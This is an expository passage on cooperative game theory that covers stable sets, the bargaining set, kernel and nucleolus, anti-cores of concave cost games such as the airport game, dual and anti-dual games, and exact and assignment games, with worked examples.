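An imputation x dominates another imputation y if, for some coalition S, x gives every member of S more than y does and x(S) ≤ v(S). A set of imputations is stable if no imputation in it dominates another and every imputation outside it is dominated by one inside it. A game can have many stable sets or none. Shapley proved that the core of a convex game is its only stable set.

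An imputation dominates another through a coalition S only if it gives every member of S more and gives S at most v(S) in total. No imputation can dominate a core allocation, because a core allocation already gives S at least v(S). It remains to show that some core allocation dominates each imputation y outside the core. Under y, at least one coalition receives less than its worth. Let S be a coalition with the largest shortfall per member, g = (v(S) − y(S))/|S|. We construct an allocation x by giving each member of S their payoff in y plus g, so that S receives exactly v(S). The other players then join S one at a time and receive their marginal contributions. The result is a core allocation that dominates y through S.

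To check that x is in the core, take any coalition T. The members of T in S receive at least v(S ∩ T), because no coalition has a shortfall of more than g per member. By convexity, the other members of T receive at least v(S ∪ T) − v(S), which is at least v(T) − v(S ∩ T). So the members of T together receive at least v(T).

With a = 0.4, the division (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives players 2 and 3 together 0.2 less than their joint worth. The construction moves 0.1 from player 1 to each of them, giving (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which is in the core.

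The core of a convex game is its only stable set. Every stable set must contain the whole core, because nothing dominates a core allocation. It cannot contain anything else, because some core allocation dominates each imputation outside the core.

With a = 0.6, the core is not stable. The division (0.6, 0.4, 0) is not in the core, since players 2 and 3 together receive 0.4 and could earn 0.6. But no core allocation dominates it, because every pair includes player 1 or player 2, and no core allocation gives either of them more than 0.4.

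### The bargaining set, the kernel and the nucleolus

The bargaining set, introduced by Aumann and Maschler, accounts for how players could respond to a threat. A player k has an objection against a player l if some coalition with k but without l can give every member more than they receive now. Player l has a counter-objection if some coalition with l but without k can give its members at least what they receive now, and at least what k offered to any of them who were in k's coalition. The bargaining set consists of the imputations at which every objection has a counter-objection.

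The bargaining set always contains the core, since nobody can object to a core allocation. According to *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026), it is never empty. In the three-player game where each pair earns a = 0.8 and all three together earn 1, the core is empty, but the bargaining set contains the equal division. If player 1 objects against player 3 by proposing to partner with player 2, player 1 must get more than 1/3, so player 2 gets less than 0.8 − 1/3. Player 3 can offer player 2 the same amount and still keep 1/3.

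Maschler and colleagues proved that the bargaining set of a convex game equals its core. The excess of a coalition S at an imputation x is v(S) − x(S), the amount S would gain by leaving. If x is not in the core, the largest excess is positive. Excesses satisfy the same convexity inequality as the worths, so if two coalitions have the largest excess, so do their union and intersection. The empty coalition and N both have an excess of 0, so neither has the largest excess. Hence some player k belongs to every coalition with the largest excess, and some player l belongs to none of them. Maschler and colleagues then showed that k has an objection against l that l cannot counter, so x is not in the bargaining set.

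In the division (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with a = 0.4, only {2,3} has a positive excess. Player 2 can object against player 1 by offering player 3 an equal split of 0.4. Player 1 cannot counter, because he would need 0.8 for himself and he and player 3 can earn at most 0.4 together.

This also simplifies the calculation. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) recounts Deng and Papadimitriou's conjecture that, for games defined by a network with weighted links, deciding whether an allocation is in the bargaining set is complete for a class of problems believed to be harder than NP. In a convex game, the question reduces to whether the allocation is in the core, which efficient algorithms can answer.

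The kernel is defined by comparing players two at a time. For players k and l, take the largest excess among coalitions that contain k but not l, and the largest among those that contain l but not k. An imputation is in the kernel if, for every pair, these two numbers are equal or the player with the smaller number gets only what he is worth alone. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley, in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*, describe it as an equilibrium in which each pair splits the difference between the outcomes they could impose on each other with their best allies. The nucleolus, which Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura credit to David Schmeidler, is the imputation that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. It is always a single point, and it lies in the kernel.

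The kernel can contain points other than the nucleolus, and some of them may lie outside the core even if the core is not empty. Maschler and colleagues showed in 1967 that the kernel of a convex game is inside the core and never on its edge. *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games* recounts that, in the version published in 1972, they proved that the kernel of a convex game contains only the nucleolus.

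In the running example with a between 0 and 1/2, the nucleolus and the Shapley value are both the equal division because the players are all alike, but in general they differ. Suppose the pair {1,2} is worth 0.6, the other pairs and the single players are worth 0, and all three players together are worth 1. This game is convex, and player 3 receives between 0 and 0.4 in its core. The nucleolus is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which gives player 3 the midpoint of that range, so player 3 and the pair {1,2} each receive 0.2 more than their worth. The Shapley value is about (0.43, 0.43, 0.13), since player 3 adds 0.4 if he enters last and nothing otherwise.

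## Concave games and the anti-core

The anti-core of a game v consists of the allocations x with x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≤ v(S) for every coalition S, so v(S) is the most that S can receive, rather than the least as in the core. A concave game always has a non-empty anti-core, and the proofs for convex games carry over with the inequalities reversed.

### Costs and ceilings

In a cost game, c(S) is the lowest cost at which the members of S can serve themselves, and xᵢ is what player i pays. If a coalition S pays more than c(S) in total, its members have a reason to leave, because they could serve themselves and each pay less. No coalition has a reason to leave exactly when x(S) ≤ c(S) for every S, so the stable ways to share the total cost form the anti-core of c.

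Most writers on cost sharing call the anti-core of a cost game c its core. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, reverses the core inequalities for cost games, and Márkus, Pintér and Radványi (2026), in *The Shapley value for airport and irrigation games*, define the core with ≤. In this literature, "a concave game has a non-empty core" therefore means that the anti-core of c is non-empty. Thomson adds that the condition matters even if groups cannot leave, because a group that pays more than its own cost subsidises everyone else.

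If v(S) is an amount to receive, the anti-core caps each coalition's payoff at v(S). *Optimistic and Pessimistic Approaches for Cooperative Games* (Atay and Trudeau, 2024) uses the anti-core when v(S) is the most that S could hope for. If a coalition receives more than this, the excess comes out of the other players' payoffs, and they may withdraw. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* (Derks, Peters and Sudhölter, 2014) offers a fairness argument for games with an empty core. If one coalition has to accept less than its worth, it is only fair that no coalition receives more than its worth.

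### Anti-balancedness

A game is anti-balanced if

Σ λ_S v(S) ≥ v(N)

for every balanced collection and every choice of its weights. In a cost game, this means that the players cannot lower the total cost by dividing their time among smaller coalitions.

A game v has a non-empty anti-core exactly when it is anti-balanced. This follows from applying the Bondareva–Shapley theorem to −v. An allocation x is in the anti-core of v exactly when −x is in the core of −v, because changing all the signs turns x(S) ≤ v(S) into −x(S) ≥ −v(S). For the same reason, v is anti-balanced exactly when −v is balanced.

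*On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (Cornet and Pintér, 2026) connects anti-balancedness with finance. Suppose each player is a possible state of the world tomorrow, exactly one of which will occur, and v(S) is today's price of a security that pays 1 if that state belongs to S. A balanced collection with its weights is then a portfolio that pays 1 in every state. If the portfolio cost less than v(N), a trader could buy it, sell a guaranteed payment of 1 for v(N), and keep the difference without risk. Anti-balancedness rules this out. An anti-core allocation gives each state a price so that the prices add up to v(N) and no security costs less than the total price of the states it covers.

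Cornet and Pintér use this connection to treat games with infinitely many players, where anti-balancedness guarantees a non-empty anti-core if the worths have an upper bound. Without this bound, the anti-core can be empty. In their example, the players are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and only finite coalitions and those that lack finitely many players can form. A finite coalition is worth its number of members, and a coalition that lacks k players is worth −k. This game is additive, so it is both balanced and anti-balanced. But its core and anti-core are both empty, because the only candidate for either gives every player 1. The payoffs of finite coalitions would then have no upper limit, which the definition of an allocation does not permit for infinitely many players.

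### Why concavity is enough

If v is concave, −v is convex and has a non-empty core. Negating any allocation in that core gives an allocation in the anti-core of v.

The marginal-vector proof also works directly, with its one inequality reversed. Each member of a coalition S receives at most what they would add if S formed by itself, and these amounts add up to v(S), so x(S) ≤ v(S) for every marginal vector x.

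The results on the shape of the core also carry over. The corners of a concave game's anti-core are its marginal vectors, the Shapley value lies inside it, and v(S) is the largest total that S receives in any anti-core allocation. But the effect of the order is reversed, so a player never receives more by entering later, which is an advantage when the game describes costs.

### The airport game

Three airlines need runways that cost 10, 20 and 30. A runway that is long enough for one aircraft also serves all smaller ones, so a coalition pays only for the longest runway that any of its members needs:

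| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An airline that joins a coalition adds the difference between its own runway cost and the coalition's, or nothing if the coalition's runway is already long enough. The runway never gets shorter as the coalition grows, so the added cost never rises and the game is concave.

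The runway can also be split into three segments that cost 10 each. All three airlines use the first segment, airlines 2 and 3 use the second, and only airline 3 uses the third. A coalition pays for a segment if at least one of its members uses it. The cost game of the courier who pays 1 for each town he visits has the same form, with towns in place of segments. Márkus and colleagues prove that the airport game is concave by writing it as a sum of single-segment cost games, each of which is concave.

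If the airlines arrive one at a time and each pays for the extension it needs, the six orders give four different allocations:

| Order | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 3.33 | 8.33 | 18.33 |

The anti-core is a quadrilateral with corners (10, 10, 10), (10, 0, 20), (0, 20, 10) and (0, 0, 30). It contains every division of 30 in which no airline pays a negative amount, airline 1 pays at most 10, and airlines 1 and 2 together pay at most 20. Thomson points out that limits like these on groups of the smallest airlines are enough for any number of airlines. With non-negative payments, a coalition never pays more than the group of all airlines whose needs are no greater than its largest member's. If that group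 pays no more than the cost of its runway, neither does the coalition, which needs the same runway. This reduces the number of limits on groups from 2ⁿ − 1 to n.

The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which splits each segment's cost equally among the airlines that use it. Airline 1 therefore pays 10/3, airline 2 pays 10/3 + 10/2, and airline 3 pays 10/3 + 10/2 + 10. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found that a rule already proposed for airport landing charges gives the Shapley value.

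Thomson's survey matches other cost-sharing rules with solutions of the game. For these three airlines, the rules choose quite different points of the anti-core:

| Solution | Payments | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (3.33, 8.33, 18.33) | the users of each segment share its cost equally |
| Dutta–Ray solution | (10, 10, 10) | payments are as equal as the anti-core allows |
| Nucleolus | (5, 7.5, 17.5) | the smallest saving of any coalition is as large as possible |
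| Modified nucleolus | (0, 10, 20) | each airline saves the same amount, 10 |

Under the Dutta–Ray solution, airline 1 pays 10, the same as for its own runway, so it gains nothing by cooperating. Under the nucleolus, airline 1 saves 5, and airlines 2 and 3 together also save 5. No division can save both airline 1 and the other two more than 5, because one runway for airline 1 and another for airlines 2 and 3 would cost 40 in total, while a runway shared by all three costs 30. Concavity guarantees that a stable division exists but does not determine which of these principles to use.

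The segments can also branch, and Márkus and colleagues study this case with farmers who share an irrigation ditch. In one of their examples, one branch is a section that costs 12 and serves only farmer 1. The other branch has a section that costs 5 and serves farmers 2 and 3, followed by one that costs 8 and serves only farmer 3. The game is concave for the same reason as before, and splitting the cost of each section equally among the farmers it serves gives the Shapley value (12, 2.5, 10.5). Since the two branches have no section in common, farmer 1 pays exactly 12 in every anti-core allocation.

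### The dual game

The dual of a game v is the game v* with

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S).

If v describes earnings, v*(S) is what remains for S after the other players take their own worth. Oishi (2019), in *A General Derivation of Axiomatizations for Allocation Rules*, describes it as the amount that the others cannot prevent S from obtaining. If c describes costs, c*(S) is the incremental cost of S, meaning the extra cost of serving S when everyone else is already served.

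The anti-core of v is the core of v*. The two games have the same total, because v*(N) = v(N) − v(∅) = v(N). For any allocation x of this total, x(N∖S) = v(N) − x(S), so

x(S) ≤ v(S) exactly when x(N∖S) ≥ v(N) − v(S) = v*(N∖S).

Because N∖S runs through all the coalitions as S does, a division of v(N) gives every coalition S at most v(S) exactly when it gives every coalition S at least v*(S). The anti-core of v is therefore the core of v*. Since the dual of v* is v, the core of v is also the anti-core of v*.

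For costs, this means that no group pays more than its stand-alone cost exactly when no group pays less than its incremental cost. Suppose the airlines pay 12, 8 and 10. Airline 1 pays 2 more than the 10 its runway would cost alone, and airlines 2 and 3 together pay 2 less than the 20 that serving them adds. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Subsidy-Free Pricing* explains overpayment and hidden subsidies in this way, provided that the supplier earns only normal profits. This condition is necessary because if the airlines paid 12, 9 and 11, the supplier would collect 32 for a runway that costs 30, and airline 1 would pay too much without anyone else paying too little. Gerald Faulhaber defined cross-subsidy rigorously in a 1975 article. In *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services* (2005), he wrote that people had often misunderstood and misapplied the stand-alone and incremental cost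 tests.

Duality also turns concave games into convex ones. When player i joins S in the game v*, he adds

v*(S ∪ {i}) − v*(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S ∪ {i})),

which is what he adds in v to the players outside S. As S grows, fewer players remain outside it. If contributions in v never rise as coalitions grow, contributions in v* therefore never fall. This gives another proof that a concave game v has a non-empty anti-core, because v* is convex and its core is the anti-core of v.

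The formula also shows that, for any order of the players, the marginal vector in v* equals the marginal vector of the reversed order in v. The two games therefore have the same marginal vectors and, since the Shapley value is the average of these vectors over all orders, the same Shapley value.

The dual of the airport game describes an auction. Suppose three buyers value an object at 10, 20 and 30, and the price rises from 0 until only one bidder remains. Some buyers may form a ring in which only the member with the highest valuation bids. A ring without buyer 3 gains nothing. A ring with buyer 3 wins the object and pays the highest valuation outside the ring, so it gains 10 if buyer 3 is alone or with buyer 1, 20 if he is with buyer 2, and 30 if all three take part. These worths are the incremental costs in the airport game, and Oishi notes that the two games are always dual. The gain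 of 30 to the ring of all three buyers therefore has the same stable divisions as the cost of the runway. The Shapley value is also (3.33, 8.33, 18.33), here as payments to the buyers.

If a game is balanced, its dual is anti-balanced, as Cornet and Pintér state. The weights of any balanced collection other than {N} sum to some L > 1. Each player belongs to coalitions with total weight 1, and so is outside coalitions with total weight L − 1. The complements therefore form a balanced collection with weights λ_S/(L − 1), and the condition on v for the original collection is equivalent to the reversed condition on v* for the complements. In the three-player running example, the three pairs each have weight 1/2, and their complements are the three single players, each with weight 1. The condition 3a/2 ≤ 1 on the pairs becomes 3(1 − a) ≥ 1 on the single players of the dual.

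### The anti-dual

Changing the sign turns a convex game into a concave one, and so does taking the dual. Doing both gives a convex game again. Oishi and Nakayama (2009), in *Anti-Dual of Economic Coalitional TU Games*, introduced this game, −v*, as the anti-dual of v. For every game v, the following are equivalent:

- v is convex;
- −v is concave;
- v* is concave;
- −v* is convex.

For the running example with a = 0.4, whose core is a hexagon, the four games are:

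| Game | One player | Two players | Three players | Type | Non-empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | convex | core: the hexagon |
| −v | 0 | −0.4 | −1 | concave | anti-core: the hexagon with signs changed |
| v* | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | concave | anti-core: the hexagon |
| −v* | −0.6 | −1 | −1 | convex | core: the hexagon with signs changed |

Oishi (2015) points out in *Duality and anti-duality for cooperative game theory with economic applications* that taking the anti-dual of a game always preserves convexity and balancedness, while taking the dual may not preserve either. A theorem about all convex games therefore has a counterpart that also covers all convex games, with the sign of every allocation reversed.

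The counterpart of a property can be a different property, however. Oishi, Nakayama and colleagues (2016), in *Duality and anti-duality in TU games applied to solutions, axioms, and axiomatizations*, used anti-duality to derive new characterisations of solutions from known ones. Dietzenbacher and Yanovskaya (2020), in *Antiduality in exact partition games*, found an error in some of the results. One property requires that no coalition can give each of its members more by dividing its worth equally, and Oishi and colleagues had assumed that it was its own counterpart. In Dietzenbacher and Yanovskaya's example, a convex game, players 1 and 2 together earn 2, with or without player 3, and every other coalition earns 0. The division (1, 0, 1) has the property because player 1 receives an equal share of 2. In the anti-dual, the division becomes (−1, 0, −1), which lacks the property because player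 3 could get 0 alone. The correct counterpart is that every coalition has at least one member who receives no more than an equal share of what the coalition adds to the other players.

The savings game is a third convex game associated with a concave cost game c, besides −c and c*. It assigns each coalition S the sum of its members' stand-alone costs minus c(S), which is the amount they save by cooperating. It is convex because it equals −c plus an additive game. In the airport game, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} save 10, 10 and 20, and all three airlines save 30. An allocation of savings is in the core of the savings game exactly when the corresponding payments are in the anti-core of c. The Shapley value gives the airlines savings of 6.67, 11.67 and 11.67, which are their stand-alone runway costs minus their payments.

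### Only additive games have both sets

Only additive games have both a core and an anti-core allocation, a result that Derks and colleagues state in terms of balancedness. It follows that a non-additive concave game has an empty core and a non-additive convex game has an empty anti-core.

Suppose x is in the core of v and y is in the anti-core. For any coalition S,

v(S) + v(N∖S) ≤ x(S) + x(N∖S) = v(N) = y(S) + y(N∖S) ≤ v(S) + v(N∖S).

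The two ends are equal, so every inequality is an equality. Since x(S) ≥ v(S) and x(N∖S) ≥ v(N∖S), the sums on the left can be equal only if x(S) = v(S). This holds for every coalition S, so each coalition's worth is the sum of its members' payoffs in x, and the game is additive. The same argument applies to y, so x and y are the same allocation.

If the airport numbers were earnings, the core would be empty, because airline 1 would demand at least 10 and airlines 2 and 3 together at least 30, but there would be only 30 to divide. Whether a concave game has stable divisions therefore depends on whether its values are earnings or costs.

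A game's core and anti-core can also both be empty. In the running example, the core is empty when a is greater than 2/3. The anti-core is empty for every a, because any allocation in it would give each player at most 0, but the three players have to divide 1. The converse of the concavity result fails too, since some cost games, such as the dual of the running example at a = 0.6, have a non-empty anti-core without being concave.

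For games with neither a core nor an anti-core, Derks and colleagues propose the undominated set, which is never empty and equals the core or the anti-core whenever one of these exists. An allocation belongs to this set if it meets two conditions. First, among the coalitions that receive at most their worth, moving money between players cannot give more to one that receives less than its worth without taking from another. Second, among the coalitions that receive at least their worth, moving money between players cannot give more to one that receives more than its worth without taking from another.

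With a = 0.8, the undominated set consists of the divisions in which each player receives at least 0.2. Every single player then receives at least his worth and every pair at most its worth, so the core's condition holds for the single players and the anti-core's for the pairs. Moving money between players cannot raise one pair's payoff without lowering another's, because the pairs' payoffs always add up to 2. The same is true of the single players, whose payoffs always add up to 1. The division (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is not in the set, because players 1 and 2 together receive 0.9, which is more than their worth, while the other two pairs receive less than theirs. If players 1 and 2 each give 0.05 to player 3, both of those other pairs gain.

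## Games with a non-empty core that are not convex

Convexity guarantees a non-empty core and concavity a non-empty anti-core, but neither condition is necessary. Between convex games and balanced games lie two other classes:

convex ⊂ exact ⊂ totally balanced ⊂ balanced.

Each class strictly contains the one before it. Studený and Kratochvíl (2021), in *Facets of the cone of exact games*, credit David Schmeidler with showing in 1972 that every convex game is exact and every exact game is totally balanced.

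Convex games are exact because, when the members of a coalition S enter first, the resulting core allocation gives S exactly v(S). An exact game has such an allocation for every S. The payoffs of the members of S then divide v(S) and give every coalition inside S at least its worth, so they form a core allocation of the subgame on S. Every subgame of an exact game therefore has a non-empty core, which makes the game totally balanced. A totally balanced game is balanced because the whole game is one of its own subgames.

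With two players, all four classes coincide, since each requires only that the pair be worth at least as much as the two players apart. With three players, the exact and convex games are the same, but the other classes differ. With four players, all four classes differ.

Two earlier examples are balanced but not totally balanced. If pairs have a negative worth in the running example, the core is non-empty, but two players do better apart than as a pair, so their subgame has an empty core. In Shapley and Shubik's four-player game, three of the players form a majority game with an empty core.

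### Totally balanced games that are not exact

The running example with a = 0.6 is totally balanced but neither convex nor exact, since each player is worth 0 alone but receives at least 0.2 in every core allocation. None of its six marginal vectors is in the core, but their average, the Shapley value, is in the core and gives each player 1/3.

The core is also not large in Sharkey's sense. The payments (0, 0.6, 0.6) give every coalition at least its worth and add up to 1.2, but we cannot reduce them to a core allocation, because every core allocation gives player 1 more than 0.

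In the glove game, players 1 and 2 each own a right glove, and player 3 owns the only left glove. A pair of gloves sells for 1 and a single glove for nothing, so the coalitions {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3} are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. In any core allocation, players 1 and 3 together receive at least 1, which leaves nothing for player 2. Player 1 receives nothing for the same reason, so the only core allocation is (0, 0, 1). Every subgame also has a non-empty core, because a coalition that includes player 3 can give him its whole worth, and a coalition without him is worth 0. But the game is not exact, because player 3 is worth 0 alone and receives 1 in the only core allocation.

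Van Velzen and colleagues use this game to show that a game can have four of its six marginal vectors in the core without being convex. In the other two, player 3 enters first and adds nothing, so the next player receives 1. The convexity inequality fails because player 1 adds 1 to player 3 alone but 0 to players 2 and 3 together.

The Shapley value is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). It is not in the core, because players 1 and 3 together receive 5/6 but could earn 1 on their own. Players 1 and 2 each receive 1/6 because each adds 1 in one of the six orders in which the players can join.

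In the glove game, a coalition is worth the smaller of its number of left gloves and its number of right gloves. Each number defines an additive game, with individual worths of (0, 0, 1) for left gloves and (1, 1, 0) for right gloves. According to Kroupa and Studený (2018), in *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games*, Kalai and Zemel proved that a game is totally balanced exactly when it is the minimum of finitely many additive games. For an exact game, we can choose all these additive games from the core. That is impossible here because the right-glove worths add up to 2 and the players have only 1 to divide.

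### Exact games that are not convex

For any allocation x and any two coalitions S and T,

x(S) + x(T) = x(S ∪ T) + x(S ∩ T).

If x is in the core and gives both S ∪ T and S ∩ T exactly their worth, it follows that

v(S) + v(T) ≤ x(S) + x(T) = v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T),

which is the convexity inequality for S and T. Exactness supplies an allocation that is tight for any one coalition, but not necessarily for two at once. One is enough if S ∪ T = N, because every core allocation gives N exactly its worth. It is also enough if S and T are disjoint, because the empty coalition always receives exactly 0.

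With three players, no other case can arise, because two coalitions that are not nested are either disjoint or two different pairs, whose union is N. Every exact three-player game is therefore convex, as Csóka, Herings and Kóczy (2007) prove in *Balancedness Conditions for Exact Games*.

With four players, two pairs that share a player leave one player out. Of the 24 inequalities in the two-player form of convexity, exactness guarantees the six in which the coalitions are disjoint and the six in which their union is N. The other twelve have the form v({i,j}) + v({i,k}) ≤ v({i,j,k}) + v({i}), and some of them can fail in an exact game.

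Suppose single players are worth 0, pairs 2, groups of three 3, and all four players 6. The following allocations divide 6 and are all in the core:

| Allocation | Least paid player | Least paid pair | Least paid group of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 2, 2) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Worth | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The allocation (0, 2, 2, 2) gives player 1 exactly his worth, (1, 1, 2, 2) gives players 1 and 2 together exactly their worth as a pair, and (1, 1, 1, 3) gives players 1, 2 and 3 together exactly their worth as a group. All players are alike, so we can rearrange the payoffs to do the same for any other coalition, and the game is exact.

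In one four-player game, coalitions of one, two, three and four players are worth 0, 2, 3 and 6. The core is non-empty because it contains the equal split, which gives each player 1.5. But the game is not convex, because the third player to join a coalition adds 1, while the second adds 2. For example, {1,2} and {1,3} are worth 4 in total, while their union {1,2,3} and intersection {1} are worth 3 in total. No marginal vector is in the core, because each one gives 0 and 1 to two players who could earn 2 as a pair.

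A game is convex if and only if all its subgames are exact, so this game must have a subgame that is not exact. In fact, none of its three-player subgames is exact. In the subgame of players 1, 2 and 3, each pair must receive at least 2 of the total 3, so the only core allocation is (1, 1, 1). The subgame is not exact because no core allocation gives any player exactly his worth of 0.

Despite this, the core shares some properties with the core of a convex game. *Large cores and exactness* (Biswas, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 1999) shows that every exact game with three or four players has a large core, but that some exact games with more players do not. It also shows that exactness, a large core and a stable core are equivalent in totally balanced games whose players are all alike. The core of this four-player game is therefore a stable set, whereas the core of the running example at a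 = 0.6 is not.

The glove market is another example. If players 1 and 2 each own a right glove and players 3 and 4 each own a left glove, each coalition's worth is the smaller of its totals under the allocations (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Both allocations sum to 2, the worth of the grand coalition, so both are in the core and the game is exact. It is not convex, because {1,3} and {1,4} are worth 1 each, while their union {1,3,4} is worth 1 and their intersection {1} is worth 0.

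### A test for exactness with one negative weight

Csóka and colleagues characterised exact games by a version of balancedness. A game is exact if and only if Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for all weights that add up to 1 for every player, where one coalition may have a negative weight. The negative weight comes from the linear program behind the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. When we look for a core allocation that gives a coalition D exactly v(D), the constraint on D is an equation, which still holds when multiplied by a negative number. If we interpret weights as the time players spend in each coalition, a negative weight on D leaves its members more than one unit of time to spend in other coalitions.

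For a = 0.6, the game is not exact. Weights of 1 on {1,2} and {1,3} and −1 on {1} add up to 1 for every player, but the weighted worth is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0 = 1.2, which is more than v(N) = 1.

Csóka and colleagues also use negative weights to show that a totally balanced game need not be exact, even if it satisfies the convexity inequalities for all coalitions with S ∪ T = N. In their four-player example, all four players together are worth 2, every coalition of two or three players that includes player 1 is worth 1, and all other coalitions are worth 0. The game is totally balanced because player 1 can receive everything in any subgame that includes him. It satisfies the inequalities for S ∪ T = N because no two coalitions smaller than N are worth more than 2 together. It is not exact because if player 1 received only 0, his worth alone, each of the other three would need at least 1, and there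 are only 2 to divide. The corresponding weights are 1 on each pair with player 1 and −2 on player 1 alone.

A game is exact if and only if its anti-dual is exact, so an exact game and its anti-dual must both be totally balanced. In the anti-dual of the running example at a = 0.6, single players are worth −0.4 and pairs are worth −1. Two players are therefore worth −0.8 in total separately but only −1 together, so the anti-dual is not totally balanced and the running example is not exact. Kroupa and Studený conjectured that a game is exact whenever it and its anti-dual are both totally balanced. This is true for up to five players, but Studený and Kratochvíl found a counterexample with more players.

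### Conclusions that do not follow

None of the following games is convex, but they all have a non-empty core:

| Game | Totally balanced | Exact | Marginal vectors in the core | Shapley value in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, a = 0.6 | yes | no | 0 of 6 | yes |
| One left glove, two right gloves | yes | no | 4 of 6 | no |
| Two left gloves, two right gloves | yes | yes | 16 of 24 | yes |
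| Four players, worths 0, 2, 3 and 6 by size | yes | yes | 0 of 24 | yes |
| Shapley and Shubik's game with a majority game inside | no | no | 18 of 24 | yes |

A game that is not convex may have an empty or a non-empty core. The running example fails the same convexity inequality at a = 0.6 and at a = 0.8, but its core is non-empty at 0.6 and empty at 0.8. Failing the convexity test implies only that at least one marginal vector lies outside the core.

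If at least one marginal vector is in the core, the core is non-empty, but the game need not be convex. The core can also be non-empty when it contains no marginal vectors, even in an exact game. The Shapley value can be in the core of a non-convex game, and it can be outside a non-empty core.

Exactness does not ensure that the Shapley value is in the core either. *The Shapley Value of Exact Assignment Games* (Hoffmann and Sudhölter, 2005) gives a five-player example in which each coalition is worth the smallest of its totals under (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1). All three vectors add up to 3, so they are core allocations and the game is exact. The Shapley value is (36, 36, 41, 41, 26)/60. It gives players 2, 3 and 4 a total of 118/60, slightly less than the 2 they can earn by themselves, so it is outside the core even though the game has a large core.

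### A cost game that is not concave

Suppose a town can build two power stations for 2 each. Connecting customer A to the first station costs 2, and A cannot use the second. Customer C can use only the second, for 1. Customer B can use the first for 2 or the second for 1. Each group chooses the cheapest way to serve its members:

| Customers | A | B | C | A, B | B, C | A, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
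| Cost | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

Customer A adds 3 to B's cost but 4 to the cost of B and C together, so the game is not concave. When A joins B, they share the first station, which saves the cost of one station but makes B's connection more expensive. When C is also there, B is better off sharing the second station with C, and A needs the first station for himself.

The payments (4, 2, 2) add up to 8, and no coalition pays more than its cost, so the anti-core is non-empty. A pays 4, A and B together pay 6, and B and C together pay 4, all exactly their costs, while the other coalitions pay less than theirs. The anti-core contains only the payments (4, t, 4 − t) with t between 1 and 2. B and C together pay at most 4, so A must pay at least 4, and he can't pay more because his cost alone is 4. B pays at most 2 because A and B together pay at most 6, and at least 1 because C pays at most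 3.

Four of the six marginal vectors are in the anti-core. The order A, B, C gives (4, 2, 2), and the orders A, C, B; C, A, B; and C, B, A all give (4, 1, 3). If B enters first, he pays for a station by himself and the result is (3, 3, 2) or (4, 3, 1), both outside the anti-core. The Shapley value, about (3.83, 1.83, 2.33), is also outside the anti-core because it charges B and C together about 4.17, more than their cost of 4.

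By cooperating, A and B save 1, B and C save 2, A and C save nothing, and all three save 2. The same game describes a market in which B sells one object that A values at 1 and C values at 2. *Reconciling marginalism with the core in two-sided markets with money* (van den Brink, Núñez and colleagues, 2025) uses this market to illustrate why the core and marginal contributions conflict. C should get the object, so A receives nothing in any core allocation, although he adds 1 when he joins B alone.

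### Assignment games and linear programming duality

Several classes of economic games are convex, including bankruptcy games and sequencing games, according to van Velzen and colleagues. In many others, players compete for partners or resources, so a newcomer can add less to a larger group than to a smaller one. These games can still have a non-empty core because of linear programming duality.

In an assignment game, each buyer trades with at most one seller and each seller with at most one buyer. If buyer i and seller j trade, they make a joint gain of aᵢⱼ ≥ 0. A coalition's worth is the largest total gain its members can make by trading with each other. As van den Brink and colleagues explain, a trader's marginal contribution to a coalition rises as traders from the other side join and falls as traders from the same side join.

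An assignment game is convex only if each trader has at most one possible partner with whom trade would produce a gain. If buyers 1 and 2 could both gain from trading with the same seller, buyer 1 would add the full gain from his trade when joining the seller alone, but less when joining a coalition of the seller and buyer 2, which violates convexity.

However, the core of an assignment game is never empty, as Shapley and Shubik proved in 1972. Consider the linear program that chooses a share of time zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for each buyer and seller so that the total gain Σ aᵢⱼzᵢⱼ is as large as possible and nobody uses more than one unit of time. Its dual assigns each trader a payoff:

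minimise x(N) subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≥ aᵢⱼ for every buyer i and seller j, and x ≥ 0.

Let x be an optimal solution of the dual. Whichever pairs a coalition forms, x gives each pair at least its gain, so the coalition receives at least its worth. By strong duality, x(N) equals the most that the traders can gain by sharing their time. If sharing time gains them no more than trading in whole pairs, then x(N) = v(N) and x is in the core. Conversely, every core allocation satisfies the dual's constraints and has total v(N), so it is an optimal solution of the dual.

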